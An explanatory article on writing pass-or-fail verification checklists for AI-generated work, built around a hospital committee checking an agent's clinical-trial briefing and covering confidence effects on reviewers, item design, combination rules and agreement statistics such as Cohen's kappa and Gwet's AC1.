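# Verification checklists for AI output: writing pass-or-fail criteria that do not depend on the evaluator's trust

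## What a verification checklist is, and why "do you trust it?" is a poor test

A verification checklist is a list, written before grading starts, of criteria for accepting or rejecting a piece of work. Each criterion, or *item*, is marked pass or fail, and a second person can check that answer against the same evidence. The best-known example is the list that pilots run through before take-off. Almost every entry on it is a necessary condition for flying safely, as Scriven (2000) points out in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*. (Scriven uses the word "checklist" much more broadly, to include even laundry lists.) Researchers and companies now grade the output of AI systems with such lists, and many of them call the lists "rubrics", especially when the items carry points.

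An AI agent is a system that searches, reads and writes over many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose an agent writes a four-page briefing for a hospital committee, summarising twelve clinical trials and recommending a treatment. The committee asks two reviewers whether the briefing is trustworthy, and the clinician says yes while the statistician says no.

Here, the agent is the *producer* of the work and the reviewers are its *verifiers*. A program or AI system that judges the work is also a verifier. Each reviewer has given an *overall judgement*, a single verdict on the whole briefing that isn't based on separate items.

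Specialists have assessed documents like this one. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten headache specialists wrote short literature summaries. They then assessed a colleague's summary alongside three from AI systems, without knowing who had written which. In 50 comparisons, the specialists liked the colleague's summary best 26 times and correctly identified the human author 32 times. The AI systems were old and included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the ranking is probably out of date. More relevant to the committee, the team recalls that clinicians' assessments in its earlier evaluations of medical AI output varied widely and showed little agreement.

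Suppose the committee's two reviewers meet to discuss their answers to "do you trust it?" The clinician says that the recommendation fits what she sees in her patients, and that the summaries read like the work of someone who knows the field. The statistician says that similar systems have invented figures before, and that he doesn't like how sure this one sounds. Both are sincere, but neither has evidence to show the other. The question doesn't specify what to inspect (the advice, the numbers or the choice of trials), what standard it should meet, or how to check. The two may not even disagree, since she could have judged the advice while he judged the arithmetic. If the committee had asked whether the patient numbers in the briefing match those in the twelve published reports, the reviewers could have settled any disagreement by checking the reports.

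*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 correctors graded each script. They had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale that runs to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Nagl proposes making grading auditable, so that an outsider can check the standard, its application to each script and the final decision. The committee's question, "do you trust it?", doesn't let an outsider check any of these.

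The question "do you trust it?" is circular as well as vague. The committee wanted a check because it did not know whether it could rely on the briefing, but a reviewer can answer yes only after deciding that relying on the briefing is safe. A *circular criterion* is one that a person can apply only by already having the judgement it was meant to supply. "The conclusions are sound" is also circular, although it looks more like a test. "The briefing is well organised" is merely vague, because a reviewer can start assessing it without first settling whether the briefing is right.

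### Trust and trustworthiness

The committee's question also confuses trust with trustworthiness. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists treat trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever that person trusts. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) likewise defines trust in an AI system as a human disposition to rely on it, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify relying on it. So when the clinician says that she trusts the briefing, she is describing her own state of mind, on which she is the best authority. The accuracy of the twelve summaries is a fact about four pages of text, and she has no special authority on it until she has looked.

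*Trustworthiness* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition applies to data and information as well as products, and verifiability includes demonstration by objective evidence. Someone still has to write the expectations down, which is most of the work of making a checklist.

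The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust may be warranted. It may be rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, or the person trusted may in fact be trustworthy. The clinician could have excellent reasons for her trust and still be wrong, or be right without having any, so her "yes" doesn't show whether her trust is warranted in either sense.

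### How confidence and style move verdicts

This matters in practice because recent experiments suggest that reviewers' trust is only weakly related to the quality of the work when they have no independent access to the right answer.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of these with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt least sure of. Students who were not told the correct answers between conversations adopted the assistant's view on that last question 90% of the time after four correct conversations, 88% after a mixed record and 89% after four wrong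 ones. In a companion experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the rates were 95%, 80% and 61%. Having a *reference answer*, an accepted correct answer or source to compare the work against, brought students' trust closer to the assistant's actual trustworthiness.

The students could sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones. In the early conversations, on questions where they had felt very sure of themselves, the always-right assistant won 83% of disagreements and the always-wrong one won 53%, even without feedback. People who know a subject can push back. But a committee commissions a briefing on twelve trials because its members have not read them, so they are closer to the position of the student on the fifth question.

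An answer can seem more accurate just because it is marked as confident. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong dose answer started the patient on 500 mg twice a day, where the correct one gave 100 mg. Most participants also saw a marker of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned without regard to whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with a high-confidence marker scored 3.77 and answers with a low-confidence marker 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The small gap between correct and incorrect answers is alarming because it means participants could hardly tell them apart, and an arbitrary marker changed their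 ratings by just as much. Once the researchers revealed the correct answer, the type of marker no longer affected trust.

One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed beforehand habitually used the circular criterion. When a system called itself very confident, she took that as proof of a check that nobody had made, reasoning that "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

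A confident tone can also make people less watchful without changing how much trust they report. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI system's explanation of a moral judgement. The team had planted an error in most of the explanations and varied the wording from hedged to confident. When the wording was hedged, 50.4% of readers reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust ratings barely changed, so a committee that collected only those ratings would not learn that its reviewers had become less watchful.

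Omissions were the hardest errors to spot. Only 39.4% of readers flagged an explanation from which the team had removed a necessary step, while 69.0% flagged one that contradicted itself and 15.5% flagged one with no errors. Moral judgements about pictures are quite different from clinical trials, but it seems likely that readers would also miss omissions in a trial briefing. If the briefing leaves out side effects, a sceptical reader has no wrong sentence to notice.

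Professional training did not remove the problem for the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Help from a language model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so relying on it was sensible on balance. But adding a supporting citation to the model's advice made them more likely to follow it whether it was correct or not. Their rate of accepting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, and their rate of resisting incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

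Giving the committee's question to a machine does not solve the problem. A language model that acts as a verifier is an *AI grader*, though the literature mostly says "LLM judge" or "autorater". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI graders prefer eloquent but less accurate answers, and that they mark down expressions of uncertainty while human readers do not. Researchers now test for this weakness. In one example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the grader has to prefer a plain correct answer to a wrong one that asserts, as "an indisputable fact", that hair and nails grow after death.

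Scriven's distinction between criteria and indicators helps explain why tone persuades readers so effectively. Keeping accurate time is a criterion of a good watch, because it is part of what "good watch" means. An expensive brand name is an indicator, something people associate with quality. Indicators are easier to check, but Scriven warns that people become ingenious at faking them once something important depends on them. Confident prose is an indicator, and a language model can produce it just as easily when the content is wrong.

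Scriven also argues that separate items should help, because a verifier who must decide each point by itself is less prone to the halo effect, in which one admired feature influences the judgement of everything else, and less likely to see what he or she hoped to see. This argument rests on experience, and experiments have since tested it. The list must also include every criterion that matters, which is hard to achieve, or poor work will pass by meeting the criteria that are listed. Overall judgement has an advantage here because, as Nagl observes, an expert who reads without a list can recognise a good answer that isn't in any answer key.

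### Agreement and validity

If the committee replaces its question with checklist items, its two reviewers will probably give the same verdict more often. *Agreement* is how often verifiers give the same verdict on the same item, and *validity* is how well the verdict reflects the quality it should measure. Suppose the clinician and the statistician both check the briefing's figure of 412 patients for one trial against the same press release, and both pass it. The press release had a misprint and the trial enrolled 214, so the reviewers agree but have passed a wrong figure.

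The committee can learn more from disagreement than from agreement. If two verifiers give opposite verdicts on a pass-or-fail item, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may both be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among three AI models from different companies that diagnosed why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The team measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The models agreed with one another at 0.755 to 0.781 but with the human reference labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. They tended to make the same error, diagnosing a misunderstanding of the underlying mathematics where the human raters saw none.

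The human labels were also open to dispute, since the two researchers who made them began with a kappa of 0.588 and had to discuss 29 of the 100 excerpts. So the study is good evidence that a consensus of models can differ from a consensus of people, but weaker evidence about which was right. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine, where all four AI graders were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, and adding more graders that lean the same way would not correct this.

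A checklist can also produce agreement by asking only what is easy to look up. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), four raters read a set of research papers and recorded which agreement statistic each paper had used. The answer was printed in the papers, and the raters agreed closely, at 0.83 on a scale much like kappa's. Their agreement fell to 0.54 on whether the paper had misused the statistic, which was the question that had prompted the study. If a checklist asked only the easy kind of question, the committee would have twelve correct patient numbers and no idea whether to follow the recommendation.

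Theory can partly settle whether checklists avoid this. It can show that an item has only one reading and how much agreement chance alone would produce, but not that work meeting every good item is good overall. Experiments with human and AI graders can test that, provided somebody knows which verdicts are right. In some of these experiments, the producer grades its own work or is trained to pass the list. Records of checklists in everyday use show how much graders still agree under an ordinary workload, but often there is no comparison group. A case report of failure shows that a particular thing can go wrong, but not how often it does.

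## How to write an item that can only pass or fail

A buyer and a seller can both be sincere and still disagree about whether a product is good, a problem manufacturers faced long before there was AI output to check. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gives the example of a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool" in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). The label could mean half wool by weight, in which case the humidity matters, or half on average over a month's production. A blanket with a woollen bottom half and a top half of something else might also qualify. Even a buyer who insists on some wool in every coin-sized patch has to decide how many patches to cut, how to choose them and how much their wool content may vary.

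Deming's remedy was the *operational definition*. Ministry of Testing's *Operational Definition* quotes its three parts from his book *Out of the Crisis* (1986): a specific test of the object, a criterion for judging the result, and a yes-or-no decision on whether the object met the criterion. *Operational Definitions*, a training module with naval examples, applies these parts to the blanket. The criterion is that wool makes up half the weight and is evenly spread. For the test, someone cuts ten two-inch squares from specified places on sample blankets, and a technician measures the proportion of wool in each. The decision should then follow from the measurements. But the module sets no limit on how much the squares may differ, a question Deming had raised, so two technicians could still disagree about a blanket whose squares range from 45% to 55% wool.

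Engineers who write specifications follow a similar rule that every requirement needs a way to check it. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, tells engineers to consider whether they can state verification criteria and whether testing, demonstration, inspection or analysis could show that the system complies. Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, calls a requirement verifiable if someone can construct a valid argument, with enough objective evidence, that the system meets it. This is broader than Deming's definition because an argument can include steps that no instrument measures, and a briefing on clinical trials needs that breadth.

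The NASA appendix also lists words that make a requirement unverifiable, including "safe", "adequate", "robust" and words ending in "-ly". Its own checklist doesn't always meet this standard. The entry "Is each requirement correct?" is circular, because an engineer who could already answer it would have little need for the other entries.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard on requirements, distinguishes two checks on the requirements themselves. Verification confirms that they are well-formed, and validation confirms that they define the system its stakeholders intended. The requirement "The briefing has no more than 1,800 words" is well-formed, but meeting it would not help the hospital's patients.

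### Building an item for the briefing

The committee can decide which items are worth writing by starting from what it will do with the briefing. Microsoft's *Define output requirements by experience type*, guidance on evaluating AI output, recommends asking first what action the output supports, then what could go wrong if the output is wrong, and then what must be true before anyone relies on it. It warns against requirements such as "Be accurate", which are too broad to evaluate consistently. The committee will use its briefing to choose a treatment, and a wrong patient count could lead it to give a small trial the weight of a large one. Suppose the briefing's Table 1 has a row of ten figures for each of the twelve trials. The committee wants those figures to match the trials.

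The writer first names the *object*, the thing the verifier inspects. In "the briefing is accurate", the object is the whole document, so one reviewer can check the advice while another checks the arithmetic. The object here is the 120 figures in Table 1.

The verifier also needs a *source of truth* to compare them with. In the earlier example, both reviewers passed a figure of 412 patients because they checked it against the same misprinted press release. The trial's published report is a better source, but it may give one number for the patients who entered the trial and a smaller one for those whose results the researchers analysed. The person writing the checklist item has to choose which number to use.

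The *procedure* is what the verifier does, and how much of it. Checking 120 figures is tedious, so the committee may want to check only some. If two of the 120 are wrong, a verifier who checks 30 at random will miss both 56% of the time. If the verifier picks the 30 by eye, nobody can calculate the chance of missing both. Deming says an estimate of how common errors are, if based on this kind of sample, is worth no more than the reputation of the person who signs the report, so the committee would again have to ask whom it trusts. It should check every figure, or draw the sample at random and state its size.

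An item also needs a *threshold*. A trial report may give 12.47% where the briefing gives 12.5%, and a verifier who demands an exact match will fail the figure. *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (Shewhart, 1939) recounts how factories learned to allow for such differences. In about 1787, manufacturers tried to make interchangeable parts to exact dimensions, which was expensive and unnecessary. By about 1840 they had "go" gauges, such as a plug that had to fit into a bearing and a ring that had to fit over its shaft. These guaranteed a minimum clearance but did not prevent the fit from being too loose. "Go, no-go" gauges, which appeared around 1870, set both limits, and workers only had to stay between them. For Table 1, rounding to the number of decimals shown is a sensible tolerance. For less obvious cases, NASA has a useful question: what is the worst that could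 happen if someone doubled or tripled the tolerance?

Finally, the writer specifies the *evidence* that the verifier must record. For each figure, this could be the number in the trial report and the page it is on. If the clinician and the statistician later disagree about a figure, they can look at that page. If the verifier had recorded only a tick, they would have to repeat the search.

The complete item might read: "For every figure in Table 1, find the corresponding figure in the trial's published report and record it with its page number. Pass if every figure in Table 1 matches the report after rounding to the decimals shown. Fail if any differs." This item covers one part of what the committee meant by "accurate". The table below gives it in short form, with five others.

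| Pass if | Source of truth | Evidence to record | How to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure in Table 1 equals the figure in the cited trial, after rounding | The trial's published report | Figure and page number | Compare with the source |
| The trial registration numbers in Table 1 are the same as those on the committee's list | The committee's list | Both sets of numbers | Run a program |
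| The title of every reference matches the title that a journal database returns for its identifier | The journal database | The record from the database | Run a program |
| For every trial, the main outcome in Table 1 is the one that the researchers registered before the trial began | The trial registry | The registry entry and its date | Compare with the source |
| The briefing names every serious side effect that a trial report lists for at least 1% of treated patients | The trial's published report | Each side effect, with its page in the report and in the briefing | Compare with the source |
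| Every patient group that the recommendation covers was eligible for at least one of the trials | The eligibility rules in the trial reports | The group, the trial and the rule | Ask an expert |

A verifier can apply all six items without deciding whether the briefing sounds trustworthy. However, a briefing that passes them all could still recommend the worse of two treatments, so the committee can report what it checked but shouldn't claim on that basis that the briefing is accurate.

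### Common faults and their repairs

"The briefing covers side effects adequately" uses a vague adverb where it needs a threshold. The table's item on serious side effects is a repaired version. Trial reports use "serious" in a defined sense, for events such as death or admission to hospital. The 1% threshold is still a matter of judgement, but the committee can settle it once, before grading, instead of leaving each verifier to decide privately.

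Verifiers may disagree about an item that contains two questions. If a briefing gives a drug's dose but not how long patients should take it, one verifier may fail the item "The briefing states the dose and duration of the treatment", while another may decide that it is mostly right. Writing one item for the dose and another for the duration fixes this. NASA recommends one thought per requirement, with one subject and one predicate, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard requires each statement to be "singular", according to a summary by the software vendor Modern Requirements. Microsoft's guidance is less strict. Under one of its requirements, a summary fails if it adds information, alters meaning or exaggerates, so the producer can't tell from a bare "fail" which of these to fix. However, Nagl cites studies in which ever smaller items did not always help, and experiments with AI graders have examined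 this more closely.

Conditional items can also be hard to mark as pass or fail. "If a trial stopped early, the briefing mentions it" leaves the verifier with no obvious answer when all twelve trials ran to the end. Microsoft's requirement "State uncertainty when needed" is even harder to apply because the verifier must first decide when a statement of uncertainty was needed. The writer can often remove the condition. For example, Table 1 could have a column headed "Stopped early?", and the item would become "For every trial, the yes or no in this column agrees with the published report".

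Writers also often don't make clear whether an item means "all" or "some". If 118 of the 120 figures in Table 1 are right, a verifier could pass or fail "The figures in Table 1 match the trial reports", depending on how he or she reads it. The writer can prevent this by specifying "every figure", or "at least 118 of the 120 figures" if the committee accepts two errors. However, "Every reference leads to a real article" is true of a briefing that has no references, so the committee also needs an item such as "Every row of Table 1 has at least one reference".

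An item can miss errors in one direction, as the early "go" gauges did. A summary would meet one of Microsoft's requirements if it "contains only information stated in the source". That catches inventions, but a blank page would pass. The item on side effects catches omissions because it starts with the trial report and checks the briefing against it. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment found omissions the hardest errors to notice.

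Lastly, a pass should never mean that something bad is present. If an item reads "The briefing contains references that do not exist", a hurried verifier who finds nothing wrong may tick "pass" because the briefing is fine or "fail" because the statement is false. "Every reference leads to a published article" requires the same check, but a pass clearly means the verifier found no problem. NASA also prefers positive wording.

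The writer can find many of these faults by testing the checklist. Quality Magazine, a trade publication, recommends having several people apply a definition to the same objects, then rewriting whatever they interpret differently. Nagl suggests grading answers whose outcome is already known. An empty or off-topic answer should score close to zero, and the reference answer should score high. Other tests change one thing at a time in a real answer. Padding it shouldn't raise the score, for example, and removing a decisive reason should lower it. The committee could test its checklist on a blank page, then on a sound briefing with one dose altered. These tests can also expose a precise item that checks the wrong thing, which agreement among verifiers would not reveal.

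### Verdicts other than pass and fail

A verifier can't always reach a pass or a fail, even when the item is well written. Nagl argues that a grader should distinguish four states, even for yes-or-no items.

*Not met* is an ordinary fail, as when the trial report gives 214 patients and Table 1 gives 412. *Not applicable* means the question doesn't arise, as with an item about children's doses when the recommendation covers only adults. *Uncertain* means the verifier looked at the right evidence and still couldn't decide, perhaps because the report gives 214 patients in its abstract and 241 in its main table. *Check failed* means the verifier couldn't complete the check, for example because the hospital doesn't subscribe to the journal or a program crashed on a scanned page.

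Only "not met" counts against the briefing. If the form has just two boxes, a verifier who can't open a trial report because the hospital has no subscription must either mark the item as the producer's error or pass a figure that nobody has checked. Separate states also allow different responses, since the producer corrects an item that is not met, an expert looks at an uncertain one, and someone repeats a check that could not be completed. The verifier should give a reason for "not applicable", because otherwise it is an easy way to skip an awkward item.

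An AI grader that has to quote the passage justifying a pass may quote words that aren't in the work. Nagl treats this as an error in the grading system, never as a reason to deduct points. The system should run the check again, abstain or refer the item to a person.

A checklist can also allow a partial pass. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an AI grader that marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present. "Partly present" describes the work, unlike "uncertain", which describes the verifier's knowledge. The middle level preserves information but gives verifiers two boundaries to agree on instead of one. Nagl reports higher agreement on yes-or-no verdicts than on finer ones, but warns that this is partly because coarse labels discard information. For Table 1, the committee can keep both the agreement and the information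 if the verifier records the number of wrong figures next to the pass-or-fail verdict.

### How much judgement an item needs

Items that a program can check need the least judgement from the verifier. A program can compare two lists of registration numbers and get the same result every time. Comparing the briefing with a source takes a careful reader, who still has to make small decisions, such as whether "liver toxicity" in the briefing is the same side effect as "hepatic failure" in the report. The item on patient groups needs an expert, because eligibility rules rarely mention every kind of patient that a hospital treats.

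The committee should prefer items that need less judgement, as long as they still check what the committee cares about. A program could count how often the word "eligible" appears in the briefing, and nobody would dispute the count, but it wouldn't show which patients the trials covered. It also makes sense to run the programs first, so that the expert doesn't spend an hour on a briefing with the wrong twelve trials.

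One item may need several kinds of verifier. Suppose an AI grader passes an item and quotes a sentence from the briefing as evidence. A program can confirm that the sentence is there, and Hong and colleagues built a system that makes checks of this kind. The program can't tell whether the grader has interpreted the sentence correctly, since, as Nagl points out, a writer may state a rule only to reject it. Nagl leaves that question to the human examiner, along with whether the passage justifies a pass. When the fault is an omission, there is no passage to quote, so the grader has to give a reason instead.

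Machine-checked proof is the extreme case of a pass-or-fail item. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The item could be "Lean accepts the file, with no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond the standard ones". It has to rule out unfinished steps because Lean lets users leave a marked gap in a proof and carry on. Nobody has to trust whoever produced the proof, and anyone who doubts the result can run the software again.

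Suppose an AI system finds a fast algorithm for a mathematical problem that must be hard for an encryption standard to be secure, and Lean accepts the proof. This shows that the theorem follows from its definitions. People must still decide whether the formal statement matches what the researchers meant, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. If the definitions describe keys that differ from the ones in the standard, the theorem may not apply to real encryption.

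People must also work out what the theorem implies for the standard. An algorithm can be fast in the mathematical sense, because its running time grows slowly as the problem gets larger, and still take far too long at the key sizes in use. Somebody may also improve it next year. Cryptographers have to forecast future attacks, because a forecast isn't a theorem that a proof checker can verify.

### Alternative answers and errors that spread

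If a committee turns its reference answer into the item "The briefing recommends drug A", a briefing by an expert who read the same twelve trials and reasonably preferred drug B would fail. German examination law deals with the same problem. According to Nagl, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently, with weighty reasons, though a weak argument may earn fewer points. Nagl therefore proposes giving credit for the steps of the argument rather than the bare result. The committee could instead write "The briefing cites at least one trial that compared the drug it recommends with the hospital's current treatment", which a briefing recommending either drug can pass.

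Some decisions change which items apply. Nagl's example is a four-point legal question whose answer determines whether a six-point step follows. Similarly, the agent writing the briefing must decide whether the twelve trials are similar enough to combine into one average and, if they are, calculate it. With the same points, an agent that gives good reasons for not combining them scores only 40% if the committee marks it out of ten. If the committee drops the calculation and marks it out of four, the agent scores 100% for doing less than a rival that calculated the average correctly. The committee has to judge which total is fair, so it needs a rule before grading starts. Nagl would send any approach that nobody foresaw to a human examiner.

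If the agent was wrong not to combine the trials, the missing average is a *follow-on error*, an error only because of an earlier decision. German law forbids examiners to penalise the candidate again for such an error. They judge the later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, although a new mistake in those steps still counts. In a briefing, follow-on errors are typically numerical. For example, the agent copies 214 patients as 412 and then calculates the average correctly from the wrong number. It fails the item on Table 1 but passes "The average follows from the figures in Table 1", so the checklist records one error instead of two.

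Counting an error only once is fair to a student, but the committee has to think about patients, and the average is still wrong. The committee should also compare the average with one that someone has calculated from the trial reports, and reject the briefing if the two differ. Counting the error twice matters only if the committee is adding up points, not if a single failed item is enough for rejection.

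Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on alternative solutions or follow-on errors. So far, the case for these rules rests on law and good sense.

### Combining the verdicts

The simplest way to combine the items is to reject the work if any of them fails. A US military specification, in its section on *Examinations and tests*, requires inspectors to reject the whole first sample if any component or test specimen falls short of any requirement. This rule is suitable when every requirement is necessary and the tests rarely give wrong results.

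If work must pass every item on a checklist, small error rates add up as the list grows. Suppose a checklist has 20 items, each of which wrongly fails sound work 2% of the time, and that these errors are independent. Sound work then passes all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the checklist rejects about 33% of sound work. Reducing this to 5% would require items that wrongly fail sound work only about 0.26% of the time.

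How much sound work the rule rejects depends on whether the false failures are independent. The rule would reject only 2% if they always fell on the same briefings, perhaps because a few are laid out confusingly, and 40% if no two ever fell on the same briefing.

If the committee accepted any briefing that passes at least 18 of the 20 items, it would reject only 0.7% of sound work. But it would also accept about 95% of briefings that are sound except for a dangerous dose, even when the item on the dose catches the error, because a briefing that fails that item can fail one more and still be accepted.

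A mixed rule avoids most of both problems. The committee decides which errors should each be enough to reject a briefing, and requires a pass on every item that checks for them. It allows some failures on the other items. The table compares the three rules under the same assumptions. In the mixed rule, the dose is one of four essential items.

| Rule | Sound briefings rejected | Briefings with the dangerous dose accepted |
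|---|---|---|
| All 20 items must pass | 33% | 0% |
| At least 18 of 20 must pass | 0.7% | 95% |
| All 4 essential items and at least 14 of the other 16 must pass | 8% | 0% |

Having a second verifier confirm each failure would also help. If the second verifier's errors were independent and just as frequent, an item would wrongly fail sound work 0.04% of the time, and the all-must-pass rule would reject only 0.8% of sound briefings. However, more real faults would get through. If each verifier misses a given fault 10% of the time, requiring both to catch it lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81%.

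Exams usually use weighted points, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for an essay but dangerous when the answer is a drug dose. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI grader marked three judgments that AI models had written for a professional law exam. Although the grader had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance, though nobody tested whether this would have corrected the grader.

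Weights can also reintroduce an overall judgement. Some German marking schemes reserve points that the examiner awards on general impression. Nagl rejects this because a second grader has nothing to check, but would allow a limited version. It might be worth up to a tenth of the points, and the examiner would have to name what the points are for and give a written reason. This leaves room to reward a sound solution that nobody expected. Whatever the weights, a program should add up the points, because language models sometimes add wrongly.

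The committee should fix the items, weights and passing rule before anyone grades. Hong and colleagues' system enforces this for its checklist by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which changes if somebody edits the text. Graders still find mistakes in a checklist, and Nagl would then have the examiner issue a new version, document the change and regrade every script on the affected items. If the committee notices while grading its third briefing that the 1% threshold excludes a rare but fatal reaction, it can lower the threshold, but it must also regrade the two briefings it has already accepted on that item.

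## How agreement among verifiers is calculated

Before relying on its checklist, the committee can have the clinician and the statistician apply it separately and then compare their verdicts. Suppose they judge 100 items taken from several briefings. Both pass 90 items and both fail 2. The clinician alone passes 4, and the statistician alone passes the other 4. *Percentage agreement* is the number of items on which the verdicts match, divided by the number that both people judged. Here it is 92%.

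The two verifiers could have come close to this level of agreement without opening a briefing. Each of them passed 94 of the 100 items. If they had chosen those 94 at random, both would have passed an item 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both would have failed it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, so they would have agreed 88.72% of the time by chance.

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to correct for this:

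kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two verifiers' pass rates are *a* and *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is the amount by which their actual agreement exceeds chance agreement, divided by the largest possible excess. For the clinician and the statistician, kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

Correcting for chance agreement matters for AI graders because some give nearly everything the same verdict. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a criterion that only 10 of 100 pieces of work meet. A grader that always answers "not met" matches the correct verdicts 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI graders on about 541,000 judgements and concluded that uncorrected agreement systematically overstates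 how well graders discriminate.

### When nearly everything passes

Suppose the verifiers judge a second batch of 100 items. Both pass 46 items and both fail another 46. They disagree on the other 8, with each verifier again passing 4 that the other fails. The table compares the two batches, and its last row gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
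| Both pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
| Verdicts differ | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreements to the disagreements expected by chance. In the second batch, the verifiers disagreed 8 times, far fewer than the 50 expected by chance. They also disagreed 8 times in the first batch, but that is a poor result because chance would produce only about 11 disagreements between two people who pass almost everything.

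The verifiers may have worked just as accurately on the first batch. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, showed that when raters are equally accurate on positive and negative cases and make their errors independently, their percentage agreement stays the same however common the positive cases are, but kappa changes. For example, two verifiers who are each right 96% of the time would agree on about 92% of items in either batch. Their kappa would be about 0.85 if half the items were sound and 0.30 if 98% were.

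Kappa is also unstable in the first batch because it depends heavily on the two joint fails. It would be 0.16 with one joint fail and 91 joint passes, and 0.39 with three joint fails and 89 joint passes. Percentage agreement would be 92% in both cases.

Yano and Sasano (2026), in *FrameBench*, report a more extreme case, in which three people judged whether Japanese sentences sounded natural. On one set, all three gave the same verdict 94.9% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.05. The three approved 98.0%, 99.5% and 97.1% of the sentences. If they had approved sentences at random at those rates, all three would still have agreed 94.7% of the time.

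Gwet's remedy, AC1, corrects only for guesses, because he argues that people who know the right answer don't agree by luck. He models a guess as a fair coin toss and takes evenly divided verdicts as a sign that raters are guessing. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average pass rate. In the first batch this term is only 0.11, so AC1 is 0.91. Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of cases were positive and each rater guessed 5% of the time. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true value, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

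Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that this "true value" comes from Gwet's own model of guessing, so AC1 unsurprisingly falls closer to it. They also show that AC1 can be high when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. Two people who each pass 94% of items at random would have an average AC1 of about 0.87, which makes the committee's 0.91 much less impressive.

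For checklists, Vach and Gerke's objection seems more serious. A bored verifier ticks "pass" rather than choosing at random, and two verifiers who both do this get a high AC1. Gwet is still right that a low kappa in a lopsided batch isn't evidence of careless work. The first batch contains too few fails to show whether the verifiers can recognise one.

The committee should therefore report all four counts along with percentage agreement and kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise recommends giving both raw and chance-corrected figures. Stating the agreement on fails plainly also helps: each verifier failed six items, but only two items received a fail from both. If both verifiers pass everything, kappa is zero divided by zero. In that case, Rao and Callison-Burch would print the counts and mark kappa "NA" rather than drop the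 item or enter a zero.

### More than two verifiers, missing verdicts and points

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two verifiers. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, from Joseph Fleiss's paper *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters* (1971). It uses the share of verdict pairs that agree on each item. If two verifiers pass an item and a third fails it, one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is calculated from the verifiers' combined pass rate. Every item needs the same number of verdicts, but different people may judge different items.

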